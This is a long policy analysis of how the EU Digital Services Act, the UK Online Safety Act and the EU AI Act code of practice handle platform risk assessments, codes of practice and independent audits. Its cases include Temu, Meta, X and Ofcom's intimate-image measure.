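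The remedy the Commission required from Temu may matter more than the fine. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026) reports that a Commission official said platforms should not treat risk assessment "as a simple exercise", and that the Commission expected Temu to produce a "state-of-the-art" assessment based on scientific evidence and effective checks on products and sellers. In October the Commission accepted Temu's action plan. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu must analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures reduce them. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026.

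Article 34 does not mention reliable metrics. More than three years after the first platforms had to comply, the Commission has in effect added a requirement for them, for one company, by enforcing the article's broad duty. It has also gone beyond the assessment to examine the measures themselves. On 17 November it preliminarily found that Temu's product checks and penalties were ineffective and its moderation weak, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

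A frontier AI regulator would find it hard to copy the Commission's mystery shopping. The Commission could buy a charger on Temu without the company's permission, and anyone can likewise question a released chatbot. But the chatbot's safeguards may block a dangerous request, so the regulator would learn little about what the underlying model could do without them.

### Meta's four reports on scam advertisements

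Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had identified the risk of scam advertisements in its assessments. According to the European Commission's preliminary findings of 3 December 2026, the risk nevertheless "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual reports (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission found millions of such advertisements, which users in the EU had seen billions of times.

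The typical scam starts with an advertisement in which a public figure appears to have made money from an investment, using an image made or altered with AI. A user who clicks on the advertisement lands on a fraudulent page that may ask for payment details. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did not sufficiently assess tactics like this one, although scammers used them repeatedly, and did not properly assess how severe and probable the risk was.

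The Commission therefore also found that Meta did not put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, often automatically. It found that Meta did not give users adequate tools to report the scam advertisements they noticed. The Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers' identities, exchange warnings with banks, train its human reviewers better and use the best available evidence about scammers' tactics in future assessments.

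Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year. It also said that it verifies advertisers and uses AI tools to detect celebrity impersonation.

These are large numbers, but they are not an answer to the Commission's point. Suppose scammers submit 100 million advertisements in one year and a platform removes 80 million, leaving 20 million. If they submit 200 million the next year and the platform removes 160 million, removals have doubled, but so has the number of scams it missed. The useful figure would be the share of advertising views that go to scams, measured the same way each year. With that baseline, Meta and the Commission could at least argue about the same measure. Without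 it, a company can report the same risk four times and list more measures each time without having to show whether users are any safer.

The Commission has not reached a final decision, and Meta can still examine the file and reply. BEUC welcomed the findings but said several large platforms have the same problem.

### What Meta left out about compulsive use

In July 2026 the Commission had already criticised Meta's assessment of a more contested risk, compulsive use, and made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram encourage it. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission’s crosshairs over addictive design* notes that the Commission had made a similar finding against TikTok in February.

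The European Commission's complaint about Meta's risk assessment was mostly about omissions. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta did not consider the effect of features such as autoplay, infinite scroll (a feed that never ends) and highly personalised recommendations. It also disregarded available information about how much time minors spend on the apps at night, and how its efforts to optimise short videos and stories could lead to excessive use.

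The Commission thought Meta's precautions were weak too. Users can easily dismiss the time-limit tools, including those Meta switches on by default for teenagers. The parental controls work only if parents have the technical knowledge and time to understand them. Tips and links on a separate safety page did not seem to do enough. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommendations depend less on what keeps people using the apps.

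*Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls the legal basis for the July finding contestable and treats the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic. This criticism seems stronger against the redesign than against the finding on the assessment. It is hard to say whether the DSA allows the Commission to demand an end to infinite scroll, partly because researchers and companies may disagree about how much harm the feature does. But the DSA explicitly requires companies to assess effects on physical and mental well-being, and Hacker and colleagues note that its recitals (the explanatory text before its articles) cover behavioural addiction. A company that examined autoplay and concluded it was harmless would have a better defence than one that never examined it.

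The evidence also came from different sources than in Temu's case, where the Commission could find unsafe chargers by shopping. To learn about teenagers' use at night, it analysed Meta's internal data and documents, along with scientific research and interviews with experts. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be a worrying internal test result missing from its report. A regulator can ask about such a result only if it knows, or can guess, that the test took place.

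### The dispute over "systemic risk"

The AI Act defines systemic risk and the DSA does not, but Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA still does better on systemic risk. They read the AI Act as requiring a risk to meet three conditions: it must be significant for health, safety, rights or society, specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and able to spread at scale through the products that others build on a model.

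Hacker and colleagues mostly criticize the second condition, which they consider reading in three ways. If "specific" refers to a whole category of risk, such as cyber attacks, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can help with cyber attacks too. If it refers to the level of risk, a danger qualifies when the most advanced models make it significantly worse. If it only means that the most advanced models pose the risk, discrimination and false statements could also qualify. They would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the second reading best fits the law and the Commission's guidelines.

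As a result, a harm can be severe and widespread but not count as systemic because an older model causes it just as easily. Their examples include non-frontier image models that people use to make fake nude pictures of others. A model could also lose its legal status when better models overtake it, even though it would be as dangerous as before. They also object to the requirement that a risk have "a significant impact on the Union market", because discrimination can do grave damage that is hard to express in market terms. The DSA has neither restriction.

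Critics of the DSA respond that with an open list and no core definition, political pressure and negotiation with platforms can influence what counts as a systemic risk. Others worry about how much political discretion a term as vague as "systemic risk" gives the authorities, and contrast it with financial regulation, where the law gives regulators more explicit mandates and indicators.

Hacker and colleagues are probably right that the DSA captures more of the harm that technology can do to a society than the AI Act does. But the breadth of its list of risks is one reason why the published reports lack common measures, since there is no agreed unit for damage to civic debate. Their worry that models will lose their systemic-risk status when better ones appear matters less in practice, because the AI Act's compute threshold stays the same unless the Commission changes it. Their proposed reform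 is still sensible. The law would define systemic risk broadly and state separately which models have to meet the extra duties, so exempting a model from those duties would not imply that it is harmless.

The dispute matters for products that fall under both laws. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if a model is part of a very large platform or search engine and its provider manages risk under the DSA, the provider is presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding duties. The presumption fails if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. ChatGPT is now an obvious candidate for this rule. A DSA assessment of ChatGPT search might deal well with election misinformation and self-harm, but it would be unlikely to cover the model's ability to help make a biological weapon. The AI Office should therefore be slow to accept a DSA report as a substitute for an assessment under the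 AI Act.

Companies can also make the opposite mistake of assessing systems separately when the risk comes from combining them. When Grok produced sexualised images of real people on X without their consent, the harm came from an image model and a social network together. Hacker and colleagues argue that companies should assess such combinations as a whole. If one team tests the model and another examines the platform, each may reasonably think the other is dealing with the problem.

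### What the AI code requires before release

The AI Act's code of practice is much more specific than Article 34. Its safety and security chapter, for developers of models with systemic risk, singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues doubt that developers will give these other risks much attention, because the code focuses so clearly on the four.

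The developer begins with a safety framework, a document that explains how it will assess and limit risks throughout a model's life. For each of the four risks, the developer must define tiers of danger by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached, and set out the safeguards it expects to need at each tier. For example, a developer might decide that if a model can give a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen, it will release the model only with strong filters and tighter security for the weights.

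The developer then evaluates the model by running tests, considering evidence from similar models and past incidents, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the results with its tiers and leaves a safety margin for dangers the tests may have missed. If the remaining risk is not acceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold back the release.

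Finally, the developer writes a model report for the AI Office that describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer normally submits it by the time the model reaches the EU market, although the code allows a short delay in some cases. The developer has to publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may see less than it does under the DSA.

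This design avoids the most obvious weakness of the platform reports, which set no level of risk at which a company has to act. Anthropic's own policy, which predates the code, illustrates how a tier can work. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons. Meta's scam reports had no comparable trigger. If Meta had committed in 2023 to verifying every advertiser once scams passed a certain share of advertising views, it would have found it hard to defend listing the same risk in four reports.

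The code only partly solves the lack of a baseline. A tier stays the same from one model to the next, so readers can tell whether a new model has moved closer to it, but only if the developer keeps using comparable tests. AI models improve so quickly that a test can become too easy within a year and need replacing. When that happens, the developer could run both the old and new tests on at least one model so that readers can relate the two sets of results.

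The code repeats the other main weakness of the platforms' risk assessments, because the developer still chooses most of the evidence. It defines the tiers, selects the tests, decides how hard to push the model during them, and interprets the results. A phrase like "substantial help" is vague enough that a developer can interpret it in its own favor. A developer can also change its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its voluntary framework tracks, and reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The code improves on this by requiring developers to explain changes to the AI Office, but the company still writes the first draft of any change.

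Temu's experience suggests that a regulator can use enforcement to correct a risk assessment whose evidence was too general. For frontier models, waiting for enforcement would often be too late, and it would also be unnecessary. The convergence problem is hard for the DSA because the law covers many risks on services as different as a shoe shop and a video app. The AI code singles out four risks, and only a few companies train the most capable models. The AI Office could require every developer to run a minimum set of tests for each risk and report the results in the same form, while leaving developers free to add other tests.

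## Codes of practice and the protection they give to companies that follow them

A company that has assessed its risks still has to decide how much to do about them. The laws give it little help, because words like "proportionate" and "state of the art" leave room for a regulator to disagree with its decision years later. A code of practice reduces this uncertainty by setting out steps that the regulator will accept. Following a code gives a company close to complete legal protection under the OSA, almost none under the DSA, and something in between under the AI Act.

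### How Ofcom makes a code

Ofcom gathers evidence about a harm, drafts measures against it, and publishes them for consultation with an assessment of their likely impact. After considering the replies, it publishes its decisions and reasons in a "statement". The draft code then goes to the Secretary of State, who has a limited power to order changes on public-policy grounds, according to the *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) from DSIT, the science and technology department then responsible for the Act. Either House of Parliament can reject the draft within 40 days. If neither does, Ofcom issues the code, and it takes effect 21 days later.

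Ofcom opened its first consultation within two weeks of the Act becoming law in October 2023. It published its decisions in *Protecting people from illegal harms online* in December 2024, and the codes took effect in March 2025.

Some measures specify an exact action. For example, a service with a high risk of grooming should keep children out of its lists of suggested connections. High-risk services should also use automated tools to detect child sexual abuse material, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act*. Other measures state a result and leave the method open. A search company that learns of illegal content in its results should ensure that the content ranks lower or no longer appears. A few measures are even less specific, such as the expectation that providers set performance targets for their moderation. Ofcom explains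 in *Our approach to developing Codes measures* that it is less likely to prescribe a specific action when the technology for dealing with a harm is still changing.

### What the safe harbour covers

Ofcom cannot withhold the safe harbour from a provider that has adopted every applicable measure, even if it thinks the provider should have done more. A provider that ignores a measure does not automatically break the law, but Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant. A provider that chooses "alternative measures" must record them, explain how they meet the duty, and consider users' privacy and freedom of expression.

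Companies' freedom to choose alternatives to the code's measures is probably worth less than it appears. Google and the trade association techUK told Ofcom they worried that companies would be penalised for departing from the code, and Meta asked for more than one accepted way to satisfy each measure. Airbnb argued that overly prescriptive measures could lead companies to adopt what the code recommends without considering whether something else would work better. Ofcom recognises that some providers will prefer the safe harbour to any risk of a breach. A small forum without a lawyer has even more reason to follow the code.

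### One measure from proposal to enforcement

On 30 June 2025, Ofcom announced proposals for additional safety measures in *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025). One proposal was that services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including explicit deepfakes. Hash matching turns an image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with a database of fingerprints from known abusive images. If someone uploads the same picture again, or a similar version of it, the service can detect it without waiting for the victim to complain. The technology was already in use, as was StopNCII, the database that Ofcom describes as the market leader.

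| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | Ofcom opens the consultation | 0 |
| 20 October 2025 | The consultation closes | 112 |
| 18 February 2026 | Ofcom says it will fast-track the intimate-image measure | 233 |
| 18 May 2026 | Ofcom publishes its decision on the measure | 322 |
| 1 June 2026 | The government publishes its memorandum on the draft | 336 |
| 30 September 2026 | The measure takes effect | 457 |
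| 16 November 2026 | Ofcom publishes its decisions on the rest of the package | 504 |
| Mid-January 2027 | Earliest date for the rest to take effect | About 565 |

In February 2026 the Prime Minister publicly promised new measures against intimate image abuse, and Ofcom fast-tracked this one by separating it from the package. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications accelerates timeline for proactive technology requirement* reports that Ofcom then expected it to take effect as soon as summer 2026. It took effect on 30 September. Ofcom also fast-tracked a measure on how services respond to crises, which it decided on that June in *Crisis response protocol* (2026).

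Parliamentary scrutiny accounted for less than a third of the 457-day delay. The consultation took 112 days and Ofcom's deliberation another 210, while publication, parliamentary scrutiny and the notice period together took the remaining 135. Even without the parliamentary stage, a measure that had broad support and relied on existing technology would have taken more than ten months.

Some of that time was useful, because the consultation raised a problem that a regulator in a hurry might have missed. About 50 organisations and individuals commented on the measure, and some pointed out that a database may contain fingerprints of images that its operator has never checked. A service using such a database could wrongly flag lawful pictures. DSIT reports that Ofcom responded to the concerns in its decision and published draft guidance on how much of the detected content humans should review.

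Services began complying soon after the measure was introduced. Ofcom opened an enforcement programme three weeks before the measure took effect, focusing on adult and messaging services. By 26 October it had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services. Several services had begun installing StopNCII and several others had blocked UK users, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Blocking UK users may satisfy Ofcom, but it does little for victims whose pictures can still be seen in other countries.

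The rest of the package went to Parliament on 16 November. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists one new code and amendments to four existing ones. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), Ian Murray, the online safety minister, says the measures include hash matching for terrorist material, bans on users who share child sexual abuse material, and technology to find abuse images that are not yet in any database.

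In June 2025, Ofcom had also proposed automated tools to detect fraud and illegal suicide content. The decisions it highlighted in November do not include them, and it plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology to detect "a broader range of harms". If that process takes as long as the intimate-image measure did, the tools will arrive in summer 2028, three years after Ofcom first proposed them.

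Ofcom told a House of Lords inquiry that its legal duties limit how fast it can work, since it has to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and hear from companies. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the lawyer Graham Smith (2026) thinks delay was built into the scheme, because Parliament gave a regulator wide power to write rules and so had to add safeguards on that power. The Act also called for dozens of documents. In the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation by mid-2027, more than three and a half years after the Act became law.

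Frontier AI developers work to a much shorter timetable. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later, in November, according to its announcements. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, two days after Ofcom's statement. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A developer that replaced its leading model every five months would do so about three times in 457 days.

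The comparison is a little unfair to Ofcom, because a new model does not always need a new rule. A requirement to keep model weights secure makes as much sense for the third model as for the first. But a measure can be outdated before it takes effect if it relies on a fact about the technology that has since changed, such as which test can detect a dangerous ability.

### When the code becomes a ceiling

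The most persistent criticism of Ofcom's codes is that companies can treat them as the most they have to do. Suppose a video app's risk assessment shows that strangers use a feature to threaten people, and no measure in the code deals with that feature. The app can adopt every applicable measure, leave the feature as it is and still be in the safe harbour. The Online Safety Act Network, a civil society group, raised this problem in the first consultation, and several children's charities had similar worries. Some respondents, including Airbnb, also warned that companies might withdraw existing protections that went beyond the code.

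Intimate images are an example of this gap. The first codes contained general measures on illegal images but no hash matching for intimate ones. From March 2025 until the end of September 2026, a site that knew its users kept uploading the same stolen pictures, and dealt properly with each complaint, could follow the code without checking new uploads against StopNCII. DSIT accepts that complaint systems cannot sufficiently address this abuse, even when companies respond well to every complaint.

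The Online Safety Act Network proposed adding a measure that recommended every provider address all the risks in its own assessment. Ofcom refused, saying that the Act, not Ofcom, gives the codes their safe-harbour status, and that Parliament requires each measure to be clear enough for a provider to know what it must do. Ofcom must also be satisfied that a measure is proportionate, and it said it cannot assess a measure's impact without knowing what compliance would involve. It thought adding "where proportionate" would not help, because a provider still could not tell whether it was inside the safe harbour.

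Ofcom strengthened the governance measures so that companies have formal reporting and audit processes for the risks that remain after they follow the code. It noted that companies are free to do more and promised to raise the standard over time. *Holes not fixed*, a response from the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, complained that Ofcom had "broadly dismissed" the concerns about the safe harbour.

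Ofcom's reading of the Act seems right, but it largely supports the critics' point. A board may learn from a report that a serious risk remains, and the company may lawfully do nothing about it. Ofcom can fill the gap only by writing another measure, which takes over a year even when the Prime Minister wants it. A new law could avoid this gap, which exists because Parliament defined compliance by the code rather than by the risks a company finds.

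Some evidence suggests that the codes have not yet achieved much for children. At a hearing on 3 November 2026, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began. This finding does little to show why, since the measures may be too weak, companies may be complying poorly, or nine months may be too short to see a change.

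### The disinformation code and X's departure

The DSA relies on voluntary codes of conduct that companies help write. Its best-known code concerns disinformation, much of which is legal, so the EU cannot order platforms to remove all of it. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were among the first companies to sign the code in 2018. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments on matters including political advertising, fake accounts and fact-checking. Each signatory picked the commitments relevant to its services.

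Twitter, now X, signed the 2022 version as well. It withdrew in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. The Commission could not punish the company for leaving a voluntary code, but warned that the DSA's duties would soon apply anyway. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators recognised the text as a code of conduct under the DSA, effective from 1 July. CMPF describes this as institutionalising a voluntary initiative, and notes that Article 35 lists codes of conduct as a possible way to mitigate systemic risks.

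Recognition gave the code some legal weight but no safe harbour. Recital 104 of the DSA states that joining and following a code does not by itself create a presumption of compliance, but that the Commission may consider a company's refusal to participate without a proper explanation when deciding whether it has broken the law. X therefore avoided the code's specific commitments but still had to assess and mitigate the same risks. A signatory cannot answer a complaint about disinformation just by pointing to the commitments it has kept.

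This avoids the ceiling problem, but it gives companies less reason to promise much. In January 2025, shortly before the Commission recognised the code, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checking to its search results or YouTube videos, although the 2022 text had envisaged this. Companies that make generous promises when nobody can enforce them have good reason to reconsider once auditors are going to check compliance. AI developers could likewise weaken their voluntary safety policies as regulators start to rely on them.

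### Who signed the General-Purpose AI Code

Technical standards bodies would normally fill in the details of a law like the AI Act, but their work can take years. The AI Office instead asked 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a code. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that the drafting took eleven months, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants in industry, academia, civil society and government. Ofcom needed fifteen months for its one measure on intimate images. Even so, the experts published the final text about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and less than a month before the duties began.

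The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers do not have to sign, and may sign only some chapters.

When the AI Office published its list of signatories in August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

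Article 55 allows a provider to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU adopts a harmonised standard, an official technical standard for the same duties. Only following that standard will give a company a formal presumption of compliance. A signatory to the Code gets weaker protection than the OSA's safe harbour provides, because the Commission can still conclude that it has breached the Act. However, it gains a known method for demonstrating compliance, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

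Soder and Prović expected companies that stay out of the Code to face more scrutiny, which would make joining the practical choice for most. So Meta's refusal to join is less dramatic than X's withdrawal in 2023, when the DSA's duties did not yet apply to X. The Commission can now ask Meta for its evidence and fine it if the evidence is inadequate.

Refusals to sign the Code could even be useful. If Meta developed a better way to measure a model's dangers, the AI Office could adopt it in the next version. But if the AI Office responds to a refusal with only a few letters and no serious examination, other companies will start to think that signing was a mistake.

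### Listing measures or requiring outcomes

Ofcom's experience with intimate images supports the use of specific measures. Its staff could ask whether a service compares uploads with a suitable database, and the answer is fairly easy to check. Less than four weeks after the measure took effect, Ofcom could describe what several companies were doing in response. In Temu's case, by contrast, the Commission had only the DSA's broad duty to apply, and it relied on test purchases to help show a breach.

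Specific measures become less effective, though, when the harm changes. Hash matching can stop someone from uploading a known picture again, but anyone with an image generator can now produce a new one in seconds that matches nothing in the database. Ofcom's technology for finding previously unidentified child sexual abuse images partly addresses this weakness, but it comes almost two years after the first codes took effect and covers only one kind of content.

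A list of measures for frontier models would probably go out of date faster, because tests for these models quickly stop being useful. The experts who drafted the AI Code mostly wrote commitments to achieve results, such as keeping a model's risk acceptable, and left the choice of tests and safeguards open. Such commitments can apply to several generations of models without being amended.

The AI Code also deals with the ceiling problem better than Ofcom's codes do, because developers have to look for and limit risks beyond those it specifies. The OSA separates the duty to assess risks from the measures that count as dealing with them, so a company can assess its risks properly, take the measures properly, and still leave some of the risks it found unaddressed.

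Soder and Prović observe that the Code requires state-of-the-art safeguards without specifying which ones. This will make it harder for the AI Office to prove a breach. If the AI Office considers a filter too weak and the developer disagrees, the AI Office will need its own tests and experts to make its case against a company that knows the model far better. A developer may also argue in good faith that the state of the art was lower when it released the model. Such disputes can continue after the model is no longer in use.

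Some duties do not need such open wording. A regulator can check whether a developer sent its report on time, ran an agreed minimum set of tests or kept a record of who had access to the weights about as easily as it can check whether a website uses StopNCII. The AI Office could define these duties specifically and keep the broader commitments for safeguards that change with each model. To update the minimum tests, it would also need a faster process than Ofcom's. It could introduce a temporary test requirement that takes effect within weeks and expires after six months unless the AI Office consults on it and renews it. Developers would occasionally have to run a badly designed test, but only for a short time.

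A UK law on frontier AI could also limit the safe harbour to the risks that its code addresses. If a developer found a serious danger outside the code in its own assessment, it would have to act on it or explain to the regulator why it had not. Ofcom's objection is that a company could not be sure what such a duty requires. That is a strong objection for volunteers who run a small forum, but a much weaker one for a few large developers that employ their own safety researchers and can ask the regulator what it expects before they release a model.

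## Independent audits and access for outside researchers

A regulator that relies on companies' own reports needs a way to check them. Besides the Commission's own investigations, the DSA requires a yearly audit by an outside firm and gives researchers a right to obtain platform data. The OSA requires no such yearly audit, so almost all the evidence on how these audits work comes from the EU, where platforms have published two full rounds of audit reports and part of a third.

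### How an Article 37 audit works

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the company behind a very large online platform or search engine chooses and pays its own auditor. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes the safeguards for the auditor's independence. The auditor must not have sold the company other services in the previous twelve months, its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must give the auditor access to its data, systems, staff and premises.

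The auditor checks the company against the DSA's own duties, from handling complaints to assessing systemic risks, and against any commitments the company has made under a code of conduct. The Commission's audit regulation, which Eurlexa reproduces, allows three conclusions on each obligation:

- **Positive** means that the company complied.
- **Positive with comments** means that it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the company used.
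- **Negative** means that it did not comply.

The auditor must reach these conclusions with "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty. If it cannot, it has to explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

When the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for carrying them out, according to Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The company then has one month to write an implementation report. It can reject a recommendation if it justifies the decision and says what it will do instead. X's 2025 report lists each obligation with the auditor's opinion, any recommendation and X's response.

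### What the audits found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions among the 23 services in the second round of audits. Stripchat's opinion was positive, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. KPMG also audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in the system's reputation.

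| Result | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% of 19 | 83% of 23 |
| Obligations with a positive conclusion | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations with a positive conclusion and comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations with a negative conclusion | 11% | 6% |

An audit's overall opinion is a poor guide to how well a company complies, because one failure is enough to make it negative. Suppose an auditor checks 60 obligations and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion. The chance of no negative conclusions is 0.94^60, or about 2.4%. Real failures cluster in particular companies, but a service that meets almost every obligation can still get the same overall result as one with serious problems.

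Sources give different numbers of failures for the first round of audits. KPMG's percentage works out to 16 of the 19 services. Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives 18, apparently because it includes milder "qualified" opinions. Zornetta's table, which puts partial compliance in a separate category, shows outright failures at only eight services.

The improvement between the two rounds also calls for caution, because KPMG's percentages for obligations exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor stops giving an opinion on a difficult duty, the share of negative conclusions can fall even though the company has changed nothing.

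The individual findings are more useful than the totals. In the second round, 43% of the reports had a negative conclusion on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what was decided and how they can challenge it. In the first round, Deloitte applied Zalando's methods to Zalando's internal data and got different numbers from those the company had published. Booking.com had misreported how many orders it received from national authorities. LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems behind its transparency report, so its auditor could not verify the figures. The public would probably not have learned any of this without an audit.

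### Auditors without an agreed standard

The Commission's regulation deliberately leaves much of the method to the auditors. For example, it requires them to check transparency reports for material errors but does not define "material". Large audit firms objected during the consultation that letting each auditor set its own criteria would make platforms harder to compare and might make the audits less independent.

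In practice, the companies have often supplied the audit criteria. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examines how EY audited Facebook. EY mostly used the DSA's wording as its test and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had them. For complaints, Meta had defined "timely" as within 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

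Different auditors also accept very different evidence. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For Meta's services, EY accepted a definition based on the age users stated. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published neither the method nor an accuracy figure.

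KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it could not obtain enough evidence on whether users' choices had properly altered their recommendations throughout the audit period, because the system had changed so often. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while YouTube received a pass on the same duty without statistical evidence. Solarova and colleagues observe that auditors who admit the limits of their work tend to give worse marks than auditors who make unsupported claims. This gives auditors who want to keep their clients an incentive not to admit those limits.

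The auditors were especially cautious about systemic risk. They mostly checked whether a company had a documented process for assessing risks, and seldom whether its conclusions were right. EY's report on YouTube expressly gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers elsewhere. A reader will learn very little from such an audit about whether YouTube's recommendations harm teenagers. Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025, so we could not compare an auditor's view of it with the Commission's.

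### How many posts should an auditor read?

Auditors cannot read every post or complaint, so they take samples. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared how the first 19 audit reports describe this sampling. EY usually sampled 25 items when there were more than 250, and tested at least 15 more if it found an exception. One test for Zalando used 16 notices. Deloitte mentioned mathematical models for choosing a sample size but did not identify them, and KPMG gave less detail than EY.

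A sample of 25 can be enough to check an automatic process that either works or doesn't, such as sending a receipt for every complaint to a website, but it is far too small to measure how often moderators make mistakes. If they get 5% of decisions wrong, a random sample of 25 decisions has about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of containing no mistakes.

Sekwenz and colleagues propose choosing the sample to fit the risk and then having people analyse its content:

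1. The auditor decides which content to study. Posts from before moderation show what people try to upload, and posts from after it show what users actually see.
2. The auditor divides the content into groups that matter for the risk, such as languages, countries or types of media, and draws a random sample from each group. For an election, the sample has to cover the weeks around the vote.
3. At least two people classify each post separately, using a codebook that lists the relevant laws or rules. The auditor measures how often they agree, and a team of experts settles the disagreements.
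4. The auditor publishes the sample size, the method and the reasons for choosing them.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose 95% of a platform's posts are in one language, where moderators get 4% of decisions wrong, and 5% are in another, where they get 30% wrong. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%, which may look acceptable.

To estimate a percentage to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of about 385 decisions. Only about 19 of those would be in the small language, so the margin of error around the 30% would be roughly 21 points either way, and the auditor could easily miss how bad the problem is. If the auditor draws 385 decisions from each language, it can estimate both rates to within 5 points. Doing this for all 24 official EU languages would take 9,240 decisions, and twice as many readings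 because two people check each one. A company with more than 45 million users can manage that much work.

Sampling posts has limits. Dividing posts into too many groups would leave some groups with too few to study, and a harmless-looking reply such as "yes, let's do that" may break the law only because of the post above it. Sampling also cannot show how an algorithm treats a particular kind of user. Solarova and colleagues propose studying this by simulating users and recording how the system responds. An auditor could, for instance, create accounts for a simulated 14-year-old and a simulated adult with the same interests, then compare the advertisements they receive.

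### The audited company pays

An auditor that depends on a company for its fee may hesitate to criticise it. The clearest warning comes from X, as Albert (2025) explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* In the first round of audits, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. X's policy was to limit the spread of borderline posts but not remove them. FTI found, among other things, that X had treated this policy purely as a safety measure, and thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created a risk.

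X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating the same duties and might reach a different view. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

BDO was following guidance from its industry group, whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was investigating them, although it said that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip a duty because it is under investigation. Skipping these duties also removes the second opinion where it would be most useful.

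There is still little evidence that companies shop for lenient auditors. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed firms, and AliExpress moved from KPMG to FTI, the auditor X had dropped. FTI's judgments are also an imperfect standard for comparison. In the first round, FTI accepted X's arrangements for giving researchers data, but the Commission preliminarily found them inadequate and later fined X partly for that failure.

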